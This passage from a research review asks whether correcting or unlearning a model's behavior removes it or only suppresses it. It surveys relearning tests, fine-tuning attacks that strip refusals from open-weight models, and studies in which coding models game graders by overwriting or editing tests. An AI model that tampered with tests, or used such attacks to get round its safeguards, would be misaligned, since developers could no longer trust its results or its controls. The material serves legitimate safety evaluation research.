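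General ability helps much less with arbitrary facts, which a model cannot work out. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the catalogue codes of 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Before training, they sampled 50 answers per term and counted the model as having latent knowledge of a code if at least one answer was right. The model learned these codes in 2.9 passes through the data on average and the others in 11.4, so speed did track what it already knew. It also learned codes faster for terms with more disease annotations, even after controlling for latent knowledge. Perhaps those terms had left traces too faint for 50 samples to detect. But nobody had trained the model to suppress or forget any of these codes, so quick learning showed only that pretraining had brought the model close to knowing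 them.

### What a comparison model answers

The natural reply is to compare the model with one that was never trained on the behavior. The retraining data and general ability should help both models, so only the difference in how fast they learn counts as evidence that the first model kept something.

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) compared a Llama-3.2-1B model that had never trained on TOFU's forget set with one treated with RMU. They measured extraction strength, which is 1 minus the fraction of an answer that the model must see before it can complete the rest exactly. After one pass of fine-tuning on the forget and retain sets together, the first model's score rose only from 0.064 to 0.071, while the RMU model's rose from 0.105 to 0.742. Even with the retain set alone, the RMU model reached 0.412, while the first model stayed at 0.063.

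For this test, these results answer the objection that the relearning data supplied the missing information. The data contained the forgotten answers, yet one pass taught the comparison model almost nothing. Feng and colleagues found a gain on multiple-choice questions, but that doesn't contradict this result, because a model can learn to pick likely options without being able to reproduce an invented biography. The objection still applies to the WMDP-Bio experiments, which had no such baseline.

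Even a good comparison does not show how much of the behavior the corrected model kept. If that model gains more from retraining than the comparison model does, its history has left something that speeds the return. But some of the extra gain may come from repairing phrasing or fluency that correction damaged, and the comparison model has no such damage to repair because it was never corrected.

Relearning speed also reveals little when even a model that was never trained in the behavior learns it almost at once. Suppose a corrected model needs three examples to start overwriting tests again, and a model never trained to overwrite them needs four. The savings score is 0.25, but chance differences between runs could easily produce a gap of one example. The result would look much the same whether the correction had suppressed the behavior or removed it.

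## The case that speed of return matters whatever the model holds inside

If three training examples are enough to make a corrected model overwrite its tests again, its developer has a problem, even if a model that had never learned to do this would need only four. A developer or regulator mainly needs to know how much retraining toward the old behavior a correction can withstand. They can measure that by retraining the model, without determining what its weights contain.

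On this practical view, the savings score matters less than how the relearning time compares with the amount of further training someone is likely to apply. Whether the savings score is 0.9 or zero, a correction that lasts 500 updates is good enough if the model will get 100 more updates, but not if it will get 5,000.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares model safeguards to safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is informative because it specifies the attacker, the tools and the time. Likewise, a relearning time means little unless the tester reports the data and training settings that produced it.

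The objection that retraining may teach a model new information matters much less here, because someone who wants dangerous answers does not care whether the model retained them or learned them during retraining. But a model that has only become better at guessing multiple-choice options is no more dangerous than before.

### Released weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train it further. Some people will do so to remove its safeguards, and others will weaken the safeguards by accident while adapting the model to ordinary work. The developer can't recall the copies, so any test has to come before release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that a rigorous assessment should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning.

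*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI estimated the worst-case risks of GPT-OSS-120B. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. A round of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests brought refusals close to 0%. OpenAI then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking contests. It still scored below OpenAI's o3 on most tests and only marginally above existing open-weight models in biology. These results contributed to the decision to release the model despite the loss of refusals, because the training had produced little that an attacker could not already get elsewhere. Speed of return is one input to such a decision, alongside how much harm the returned behavior could do.

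According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), public disclosures did not suggest that developers of open-weight models were comprehensively testing what their models could do after someone removed the safeguards.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone state-of-the-art safeguards, including those built to resist it, within dozens of steps. Correcting a model for longer may not help. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), models trained on safe answers and then on unsafe ones rebounded rapidly, however long the first stage had lasted. Even a safeguard that takes far more steps to undo may be a weak barrier, since a forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on a fairly small model cost about $200.

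### Tampering as a conservative estimate

Most safety evaluations try a range of prompts and record the worst output. Another prompt might elicit something worse, so the result is only a lower bound on how badly the model can behave. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) propose also modifying the model's weights or activations, which gives an attacker more power than prompts alone. If tampering generally elicits behavior at least as bad as the best prompts do, its results are unlikely to understate the danger.

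To test this, they applied eight unlearning methods meant to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and saved eight checkpoints from each. They ran 11 attacks on 65 models and measured how much each attack raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio. Five attacks used prompts, and the other six tampered with the model. Of those six, two perturbed its activations, one deleted 15% of its weights, and three fine-tuned it on hazardous biology, harmless biology or unrelated Wikipedia text.

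The better of two fine-tuning methods matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. One method trained all the weights, and the other, called LoRA, trained a small set of added ones. Fine-tuning also did at least as well on 60 models as a prompt attack that the UK's AI Security Institute supplied but kept from the researchers outside the institute.

Little training was needed. The headline figure is 16 updates, although some of the listed runs used 25 or 50. A single update on 64 passages of harmless biology text raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. By comparison, one of the prompt searches needed at least 5,120 passes through the model.

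Tampering attacks matter for the practical view because their results give some information about attacks nobody has tried yet. Che and colleagues used each model's results under four attacks to predict its worst result under other attacks made through prompts. The correlation between prediction and outcome rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks.

The estimate has been conservative in practice, but this isn't guaranteed, since the institute's attack beat fine-tuning on five models. All the models also came from one base model. Success on WMDP-Bio did not strongly predict results on the institute's own biology test, so the estimate may hold for new attacks on the same task but not for a different task. The main experiments tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and a habit such as overwriting tests could behave differently.

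### Further training with undiscovered loopholes

A developer can also bring a behavior back by accident if it corrects the coding model and then resumes reinforcement learning on thousands of new tasks, some of which have graders that a program can fool.

Exploitable graders are common, and audits miss many of them. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked language models to write patches that pass a task's tests without solving the problem, then checked that each passing patch behaved differently from the reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks from a widely used set of software problems. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8%, so an audit with the older model would have cleared many tasks that a stronger model could exploit. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) found exploits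 in 22% of 1,860 tasks and notes that blocking one can leave others open. Models also use such exploits during training. During the development of *LEGO-RL* (2026), a training system for coding agents, the agents edited test files at rates between 2.4% and 19.4% before the developers added defenses.

A relearning time could help a developer estimate how long hacking might go unnoticed between audits. Suppose hacking returns after 30 steps of training on a flawed grader, and the developer audits the model every 50 steps. If flawed tasks enter the training mix just after an audit, training will reward the hack for 20 steps before the next audit catches it. At 256 answers per step, that covers 5,120 answers.

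The figure of 20 depends on when the flawed tasks arrive:

| Flawed tasks enter at step | Hacking returns at step | Next audit at step | Steps unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| 15 | 45 | 50 | 5 |
| 25 | 55 | 100 | 45 |

If the tasks can arrive at any time, hacking can go unseen for nearly 50 steps, however long relearning takes. But a longer relearning time gives the developer a chance to find the flaw before the hacking returns, provided the audits inspect the graders as well as the model. If hacking took 80 steps to return, at least one audit would always fall between the arrival of the flawed tasks and the return of the hacking. With a relearning time of 30 steps, tasks that enter at step 15 bring the hacking back before anyone has inspected them. The developer could therefore audit at least every 30 steps, or within 30 steps of adding new tasks.

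Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) report a real case with similar timing in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*. They trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on 256 coding tasks with exploitable graders. Hacking stayed rare for about 50 steps, then rose sharply, and by step 72 it averaged at least 20% of answers over ten steps. In other runs, an automated system repaired the graders as it detected exploits. Even with repairs delayed by 20 or 50 steps, hacking averaged only 0.21% and 0.38% respectively over the run, compared with 36.9% without repairs. The model had seen examples of hacking beforehand but had never been trained out of it, so the 72 steps show how long hacking took to emerge, not how long it took to relearn.

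Repairs helped much less when they came late. Lu and colleagues also introduced them after a model was already hacking heavily. Its hacking on the training tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps, because the hacks no longer worked there. On other tasks, whose graders were still flawed, it still hacked 85.7% of the time after 80 steps with the repairs in place.

An audit can also mislead because of when it happens. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that could rewrite their own tests. They tried this at first, mostly failed, and turned to honest solutions. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests and succeeded. An auditor who checked at step 20 might have concluded that the models had given up rewriting tests.

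### Speed under a different recipe

The 30 steps in the example come from one training recipe, and another could give a very different number. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding tasks with known loopholes. The same starting model reached hack onset at very different steps when they changed the task order, the learning rate or the number of answers per task. Onset also varied between runs of the same recipe. A model that hacked more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach onset.

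Supervised relearning is no more stable. Qi and colleagues repeated published tests of two safeguards and found that shuffling the training data with different random seeds could alone make both fail. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained models into misaligned behavior and back out several times. The return to good behavior looked rapid, but most of the apparent speed disappeared once they controlled for response length in the training data.

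An attacker can try many recipes and keep the one that works best, so a tester should do the same and report the worst result. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, trying 40 combinations of settings for each pair of attack and model. They discarded any result where the model lost more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge. They then scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for fuller and more convincing compliance. Every model's highest score was above 0.74.

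The same benchmark shows why researchers have to report the strength of the attack along with the result. Tuning one defense cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a weak attack of at most 64 steps with 2% harmful data, but all the defended models in that comparison scored at least 0.82 against full-strength fine-tuning.

A developer continuing its own training knows the recipe, so it can test that recipe and may even be able to predict the result. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict when a 4-billion-parameter model would start hacking under eight recipes not included in those runs. The median prediction was off by 11.3%, while estimates from five real runs of each recipe were off by 23.5%. But the simulator was fitted to runs in which the same loopholes were present and the researchers could detect their use.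 A developer worried about an undiscovered loophole has no such runs, so it would have to plant a known flaw and assume that the unknown one behaves similarly.

### How far a returned behavior spreads

Two corrected models could start overwriting tests again after the same 30 steps, but one might do nothing worse while the other also lied about its work. Direct evidence on this is thin, but related experiments suggest the difference can be large. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined models that became broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. When the training data contained reckless medical advice, the broader misalignment appeared early, and the researchers could not separate it from learning the task. When the data contained insecure code, stopping the training early avoided the broader misalignment.

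Hacking can also spread unevenly. Lu and colleagues tested their unrepaired model on two kinds of loophole that were absent from its training. It exploited old files containing the answers in 52% of attempts, but never used answers hidden in encoded system settings.

Testers who take the practical view can address this by measuring more than one behavior. When the hacking rate reaches the agreed level, they can also check other loopholes, honesty and harmful advice, and report those rates next to the relearning time. They don't need to know what the weights hold, but they do need to guess where the behavior might spread. Of the 15 cases in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* where fine-tuning did some harm, only five showed both broad misalignment and a loss of truthfulness, so a tester who checked for only one of these could have missed the other.

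### Models that nobody plans to train again

Relearning speed may matter even when a company serves a model from its own computers and never changes the weights. The concern then is whether the model misbehaves as it stands, and in experiments by Che and colleagues, fine-tuning indicated how much users could extract with prompts alone. This argument uses relearning as a stand-in for prompt attacks, so its strength depends on how closely the two match. When Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompts, but with so few models they found no clear evidence that success at one predicted success at the other.

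A model with fixed weights can still come under pressure during use. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and the hidden solution within reach. Three of the five models sometimes found the hidden solution, often only after several games, and a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. The weights didn't change, so a relearning test would not have measured this directly. A developer whose model will run for long sessions without further training would learn more from testing it in long sessions than from a relearning test.

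## The case that removal has no clear meaning for pretrained models

A developer who only needs a correction to last doesn't need to know whether it removed the behavior. Some researchers doubt that this question has a definite answer for a pretrained language model. By the usual definition, a model has unlearned something if it matches a model trained without the relevant data. For test overwriting, the comparison model would have to be pretrained on text containing nothing about cheating, tampering with tests or reward hacking, and no such model exists.

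### A behavior with no forget set

Unlearning research grew partly out of European privacy law, which lets people ask companies to delete their personal data. Yoon and colleagues' definition suits such a request because someone can list the items in the forget set. It also suits TOFU, whose invented authors appear only in a known set of questions and answers.

Nobody can write such a list for test overwriting. It might include news stories about students who cheated, forum advice on getting around a failing test, and research papers on reward hacking. It might also include the Python documentation, which explains that a later function definition replaces an earlier one. Deleting only the papers would leave most of the relevant material in place, and deleting the documentation would make the model a worse programmer.

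Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that developers can remove discrete pieces of data before training, but can't remove a pattern that a model has learned across many pieces. For example, retraining an image model without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman may not stop it from drawing Spiderman, because the model generalizes from the remaining data. Bogen and colleagues see no obvious way to turn an aim like "remove the concept of Spiderman" into a task for an algorithm. Reward hacking is more like that concept than like any one picture.

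### Documents about reward hacking

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a 2025 Anthropic study, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether training on text with no examples of reward hacking can change how often a model does it. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents, one describing Claude as a model that reward hacks whenever it can and the other describing it as a model that never does. Both sets used words related to reward hacking about equally often, so any difference between the models trained on them should come from the claims rather than the vocabulary.

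The researchers continued pretraining several models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that invited hacking. One task asked for a persuasive phone review, and a classifier checked whether the model had exaggerated the phone's features or played down its faults. A separate test used coding problems whose grader the model could overwrite. Before that test, the researchers briefly trained the Haiku models with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of their answers.

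| | No added documents | "Claude hacks" documents | "Claude never hacks" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, largest model in an internal series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Hacking, Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Attempts to overwrite the grader, Claude Haiku | 0.02% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

The effect varied across models. One of the larger models did not hack more after the "Claude hacks" documents, and the smallest did not hack less after the other documents.

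Most of the effect disappeared after the Haiku models received more realistic post-training, either supervised training on conversations or reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Grader overwriting fell to zero or nearly zero. Other hacking stayed slightly more common in the models trained on "Claude hacks" documents, though some of those differences may be noise. The "Claude never hacks" documents still reduced hacking after reinforcement learning, but not after supervised training.

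Another run comes closer to a relearning test. After supervised training for helpfulness, the models all rarely reasoned about how to maximize reward. The researchers then trained them by reinforcement learning with a grader that accepted hacks. All of them hacked more, but the models that had trained on "Claude hacks" documents reasoned about reward far more often than the rest. The documents had affected the outcome of reinforcement learning, even though the supervised training had hidden most of the difference between the models.

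These preliminary experiments used a large amount of artificial text, 92 to 150 million tokens, all placed at the end of pretraining. Ordinary discussion of hacking is spread much more thinly. But the results complicate any forget set for reward hacking, because text on the subject can make a model more or less likely to hack. Deleting all of it would also delete the text that discourages hacking.

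### Three possible definitions

Without an agreed forget set, researchers can still define removal in at least three ways.

| Removal means | Success for test overwriting | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a model pretrained without the content | The model behaves and relearns like one whose pretraining text did not cover cheating on tests | Pretrain a second model on filtered text and retrain both in the same way |
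| Losing the disposition but keeping the knowledge | The model can explain the trick and spot it in other people's code, but doesn't use it | Ask about the trick, and measure hacking across many prompts and tasks |
| Returning to the checkpoint from before the behavior was rewarded | The model hacks as often as that checkpoint did and learns to hack more no faster | Retrain the saved checkpoint and the corrected model in the same way |

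A model can satisfy one definition of removal and fail the others. Suppose the coding model overwrote tests on 2% of problems before its flawed reinforcement learning. A correction that returns it to exactly that checkpoint leaves it with the knowledge of how to overwrite tests and a tendency to do so on 2% of problems. A correction that stops the overwriting completely may remove the disposition, but if the model can still explain how to overwrite tests, it matches neither the checkpoint nor a model pretrained without the content.

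### Models pretrained on filtered text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built something close to a never-trained baseline for hazardous biology. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models after dropping about 8% of the documents for containing blocklisted terms. They then fine-tuned these filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The models substantially resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as models with existing post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those safeguards but did not improve the filtered models' biology scores.

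This supports a premise that Łucki and colleagues could not test. Their unlearned model regained most of its score on hazardous biology after 15 updates, whereas the filtered models still resisted training after thousands. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different base models and versions of the test, but the gap is very large. For specialized facts, a model that never learned them seems to need far more training than one that learned them and only stopped outputting them.

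Filtered models still learn something about the missing subject, and how much depends on the filter. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from stray phrases in English documents. They filtered medical content out of pretraining data, removing either whole documents or individual tokens. They then calculated how much compute a model trained on unfiltered data would need to predict medical text as well as their largest filtered models, which had 1.8 billion parameters. It would need about 1/30 of the compute to match the document-filtered model and less than 1/7,000 to match the token-filtered one.

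A filtered model is also not the slowest possible learner. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data and, for some models, also took one step of gradient ascent on medical text after every 50 ordinary training steps. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from the PubMed database until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. These are the results for models with about one billion parameters:

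| Treatment | PubMed tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining | 2.09 million |

The model with document filtering caught up after only 100,000 tokens, which seems hard to reconcile with the resistance to relearning in *Deep Ignorance*. The results probably differ partly because the measures did. Predicting a medical paper depends on vocabulary and style, which a model can pick up quickly, while *Deep Ignorance* tested knowledge of specific facts.

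The model with gradient ascent needed 20 times as much text as the one with filtering alone. But it had trained on more medical text, although that training aimed to make the text less likely, so its slower relearning is poor evidence that it contained less medical knowledge. Relearning more slowly than a never-trained baseline therefore doesn't establish removal, and it would count as a failure by the strict standard of Golatkar and colleagues.

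Unlearning can come close to retraining without the content when that content is a definite body of text. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes models with a component, called a sink, that a developer can switch off to make them forget the Harry Potter books. With the sink off, the model relearned the books at nearly the same pace as a model retrained without them. By contrast, ten steps of fine-tuning reversed unlearning done with negative preference optimization (NPO).

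Filtering training data may do much less to prevent cheating, because cheating is a behavior and not a specific body of text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not for propensities such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. They tested models that another team had pretrained on data filtered for harmful content, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models pretrained on unfiltered data.

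In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closest to a filtered baseline for a disposition. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models, using about 20,000 GPU hours for each, and removed most discussion of AI from one model's training data. They then gave the models scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option, such as whether to make a successor model loyal to its developers or to itself. The filtered model chose the misaligned option 31% of the time, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. But a model trained on unfiltered data plus synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems chose it only 9% of the time. The filtered model was therefore not a neutral starting point, because its behavior still depended on what the remaining text led it to predict about an AI assistant.

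Filtering did not protect that model from later training either. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the models on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, all four became broadly misaligned, and none of the pretraining mixtures consistently did better than the others. They compared how misaligned the models became but not how quickly it happened. Still, the result suggests that a model can acquire a bad disposition from narrow data even if its pretraining text contained very little about misbehaving AI. None of these experiments trained a filtered model with a flawed coding grader, so they don't show how quickly such a model would start overwriting tests.

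### Keeping the knowledge and losing the disposition

Developers may well want a coding model to retain knowledge of test tampering so that it can recognize tampering when it reviews code. If they only want to stop the model from tampering with tests itself, fast relearning does not show that the correction failed. The model has little to relearn because it retains the knowledge of how to tamper.

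*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tracked both hacking and the model's reasoning about exploits. After reinforcement learning with an exploitable reward, the researchers switched to a correct reward without telling the model. Hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. A score for exploit reasoning, obtained by probing the model directly, hardly changed. When exploits were rewarded again, hacking rebounded rapidly.

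The interpretation of this result depends on what the score measures. If it measures knowledge of exploits, the correction may have achieved what this definition requires, and the rebound was quick because the model kept that knowledge. If it measures a tendency to look for exploits, that tendency survived the correction. The score was not fixed, however, since it fell from 0.74 toward the honest baseline of about 0.15 over 70 steps when the researchers used random rewards instead.

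A disposition can also depend on the prompt. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models trained on arithmetic puzzles that they could also pass by tampering with the tests. The training prompt included a sentence hinting at this loophole. The models exploited the loophole nearly every time when the prompt included that sentence, and almost never when it didn't. On ordinary prompts, these models seem to have the knowledge without the disposition, but on the training prompt they have both. A tester therefore has to decide in advance which prompts to cover, and a good result is only weak evidence about other prompts.

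### Removal relative to a training stage

Those who think removal has a clear meaning can reply that it need not cover everything a model ever learned. If a developer mistakenly rewarded a model for overwriting tests during 200 training steps, removal would mean undoing the effects of those steps. The developer can check this by comparing the corrected model with a checkpoint saved just before those steps, whatever the pretraining data contained.

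In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) applied this standard to facts. They collected 1,051 facts about 50 famous people and trained a model on passages containing false versions, such as that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. They then used unlearning methods on the false passages without showing the model the correct facts. To succeed, a method had to restore the model's original answers as well as stop the false ones. Gradient ascent was good at stopping the false answers but poor at restoring the originals. NPO restored them in most cases, especially where the model had been confident originally.

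For the coding model, the equivalent would be a return to its earlier rate of honest solutions. Gradient ascent on Qwen3-4B in He and colleagues' cheating experiment would fail that standard badly, because the model stopped giving correct answers along with the planted ones.

The comparison becomes harder if the model has gone through other training since the mistake. The old checkpoint lacks that training too, so the developer would have to put a copy of it through the later stages. The order of the stages also affects what unlearning does, as Yu, He and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*. They first prove this for linear regression. Let *X* be the inputs in the forget set, *y* the target values, *k* the number of examples and η the step size. One step of gradient ascent on the squared error changes the weights θ to

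θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + (2η/*k*) *X*ᵀ(*X*θₜ₋₁ − *y*)

Now take two models that trained on the same data in opposite orders, and let Δ be the difference between their weights. Subtracting one update from the other cancels *y* and leaves

Δₜ = (*I* + *M*) Δₜ₋₁, where *M* = (2η/*k*) *X*ᵀ*X*

Each step enlarges any difference that affects the models' predictions on the forget set, so the gap grows exponentially. After enough steps, at most one of the two models can still be close to the model retrained without the forget set.

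Yu and colleagues found a similar dependence on order in language models. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models in four stages, varied which stage taught refusals, and then unlearned the refusals. With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, one pass lowered the average log-probability of refusals by 14.9 if the model had learned them in the first stage, but by only 2.9 if it had learned them in the last. Unlearning was nearly always slowest when it came straight after learning, as it would for a developer who catches reward hacking early and corrects it at once. These results apply to methods that use only the forget set, so a correction that also trains on honest solutions might depend less on order.

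Defining removal as a return to the checkpoint is harder to defend when the checkpoint already used the hack. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B on impossible tests, which a model can pass only by cheating, for example by editing the test file or writing code that special-cases the test. The model passed at a rate of 16% without any training to hack, and a version with such training passed at a rate of 39%. Under this definition, a correction that lowers the rate from 39% to 16% succeeds, and one that lowers it to zero goes too far, although any developer would prefer zero.

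Matching the 16% would not be enough, because, as Deng and colleagues found, a model's starting rate does not determine how soon further training makes it hack heavily. The developer therefore also needs a relearning test. Suppose the checkpoint, trained with a flawed grader, takes 20 steps to hack on half of all tasks:

| Corrected model starts at | Steps to reach 50% | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 20 | 0 |
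| 16% | 5 | 0.75 |
| 0% | 30 | −0.5 |

Savings of 0 mean the test detected no trace of the flawed stage. Savings of 0.75 mean it probably left something behind, even though the model already knew the hack before that stage. The negative score is ambiguous because added resistance to relearning may hide a remaining head start.

So removal can have a testable meaning even for a hack the pretrained model could already perform. But this meaning covers only what one stage of training added, and a model could pass the test while still hacking on about one in six tasks.

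## Which models to compare, and what to hold equal

Every savings score depends on the comparison model. Relearning a behavior in 20 steps is fast if the comparison model needs 80 steps to learn it, but slow if that model needs only 10. Ideally, the comparison model would differ from the corrected one only in never having learned the behavior. In practice, the two usually differ in several other ways, some of which also affect how fast a model learns.

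### The Anamnesis Index

Unlearning researchers have a standard ratio for this comparison, the Anamnesis Index. It divides the relearning time of the unlearned model by the learning time of a model trained from scratch without the forgotten data. Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues (2023), in *CovarNav*, write it as

AIN(α) = *r*(unlearned model, α) / *r*(model trained without the data, α)

Here *r* is the number of training batches a model needs before its accuracy on the forgotten data comes within α of the original model's accuracy. The value of α is 0.1, so if the original model classified almost all of the forgotten images correctly, both models have to reach roughly 90% accuracy.

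A value of 1 is ideal, because the unlearned model then takes exactly as long to learn the data as a model that never saw it. A value well below 1 suggests that the unlearned model kept some of the information. Abbasi and colleagues note that this often happens when unlearning mainly changed the final layers, which training can quickly repair. A value far above 1 suggests that unlearning changed the weights so much that an observer could tell the model had been altered. If the comparison model supplies the first learning time in Ebbinghaus's formula, the index is 1 minus the savings score. The coding model that relearns in ten updates instead of a hundred has an index of 0.1 and savings of 0.9.

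High values are common and hard to interpret. Abbasi and colleagues made image classifiers forget one of ten classes, using CIFAR-10 photographs and a set of ten people's faces. These are their results for three simple methods:

| Method | Accuracy on forgotten photographs | Index, photographs | Accuracy on forgotten face | Index, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on the forgotten class, ordinary training on the rest | 0% | 7.73 | 0% | 15.94 |
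| Random labels for the forgotten class | 0.83% | 17.03 | 0% | 151.67 |
| Gradient ascent on the forgotten class only | 19.87% | 45.59 | 8.89% | 151.67 |

After gradient ascent alone, the photograph classifier still recognized a fifth of the images it was supposed to forget, but it took about 46 times as long to relearn the class as a network that had never seen it. A high index therefore doesn't prove that the class was removed. The two identical values for faces may mean that both networks hit a limit on training time.

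A very low index can mislead too. One method scored 0.01 on the faces, but it had also cut accuracy on the other nine people to about 13%, which is close to guessing. Such a network might reach high accuracy on the forgotten person by labeling every photograph with that person's name.

The index also depends on how the experimenter measures relearning. Golatkar and colleagues saw fast relearning after similar methods, but they waited for the loss to fall below a threshold, whereas Abbasi and colleagues waited for accuracy to recover. The networks and training settings also differed, so an index from one study is weak evidence about the same method in another.

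### A retraining oracle for image generators

Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, made a similar comparison with small image generators. They trained one generator on MNIST's handwritten digits, then made it stop drawing the digit 1. They trained another on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, then made it stop producing male faces. For each dataset they also trained a retraining oracle, a generator trained only on the images the unlearned model was supposed to retain.

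They then trained every model for 50 updates on 20 of the forgotten images. A classifier counted how many of 128 newly generated images belonged to the forgotten class. If *p* is that share for the unlearned model and *q* the share for the oracle, each before (0) and after (50) the updates, their measure is

recovery = |*p*₅₀ − *p*₀| / |*q*₅₀ − *q*₀|

This measures how much came back after a fixed amount of training, not how long recovery took, so its scale is the reverse of the Anamnesis Index's. A value above 1 means that the unlearned model recovered more than the oracle learned.

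On CelebA, all four unlearning methods scored above 1 (1.33 to 1.53). On MNIST, all six scored between 0 and 0.32. Mandal and Gottwald conclude that the face generators still encoded the forgotten attribute and the digit generators did not, and that nobody could have told this from the models' output just after unlearning. The score of 0 on MNIST is less impressive than it looks, because it came from gradient ascent, which had ruined the generator, and a classifier is unlikely to find many images of the digit 1 when the images are unrecognizable.

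The four matching CelebA values are also weaker evidence than they appear, because each comes from a single run and all four use the same oracle run as their denominator. If that oracle learned unusually slowly, all four ratios would be too high. Classifying only 128 images adds sampling error. For example, if the oracle went from 0% to 20% male faces and an unlearned model went from 0% to 26.6%, the ratio would be 1.33, but the difference of 6.6 percentage points would have a standard error of about 5 points.

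Mandal and Gottwald had no oracle for their largest generator because training one from scratch was too expensive. For a language model that learned a hack in one stage of training, the checkpoint from before that stage is a cheaper substitute. But that checkpoint may hack at a different rate than the model being tested when the test begins, and it will have had less training.

### Equal starting rates

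A model that already hacks on 5% of problems starts closer to a 50% hacking rate than one that never hacks. In reinforcement learning, it also produces more hacks for the grader to reward.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, provide an example of how the starting level can distort a comparison. They wanted to know whether unlearning lasts longer if it targets directions in which the model's activations normally vary little. They made Llama-3.1-8B unlearn the cybersecurity questions in WMDP, retrained it on four fifths of the forgotten material, and tested it on the remaining fifth. They measured accuracy as the average probability the model gave to the right option.

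| Comparison | Method | Before relearning | After relearning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main results | Standard | 20.2% | 37.2% | 17.0 |
| Main results | Targeted | 25.9% | 31.6% | 5.7 |
| Matched start | Standard | 23.6% | 38.9% | 15.3 |
| Matched start | Targeted | 23.9% | 32.6% | 8.7 |

In the main results, targeting cuts the gain by 11.3 points. But the model without targeting started at 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so nearly five of the 17 points it gained only brought it up to chance.

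Xiao and colleagues therefore saved a checkpoint after every pass of unlearning, retrained each one separately, and compared two that had started retraining at almost the same accuracy. Targeting's advantage in the accuracy gained during retraining shrank from 11.3 points to 6.6, so about two fifths of it had come from the unequal start. Its advantage in final accuracy changed little, from 5.6 points in the main results to 6.3 in the matched comparison. Targeting did help, but the difference in gain in the main results exaggerated how much. These estimates are still quite uncertain because the fifth of the questions used for testing contains only about 40.

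Matching the two models' accuracy at the start of relearning meant they had different amounts of unlearning. The targeted method needed 208 unlearning steps to get down to the matched accuracy, and the standard method needed 96. An experimenter who equalizes one variable should check how that affects the others.

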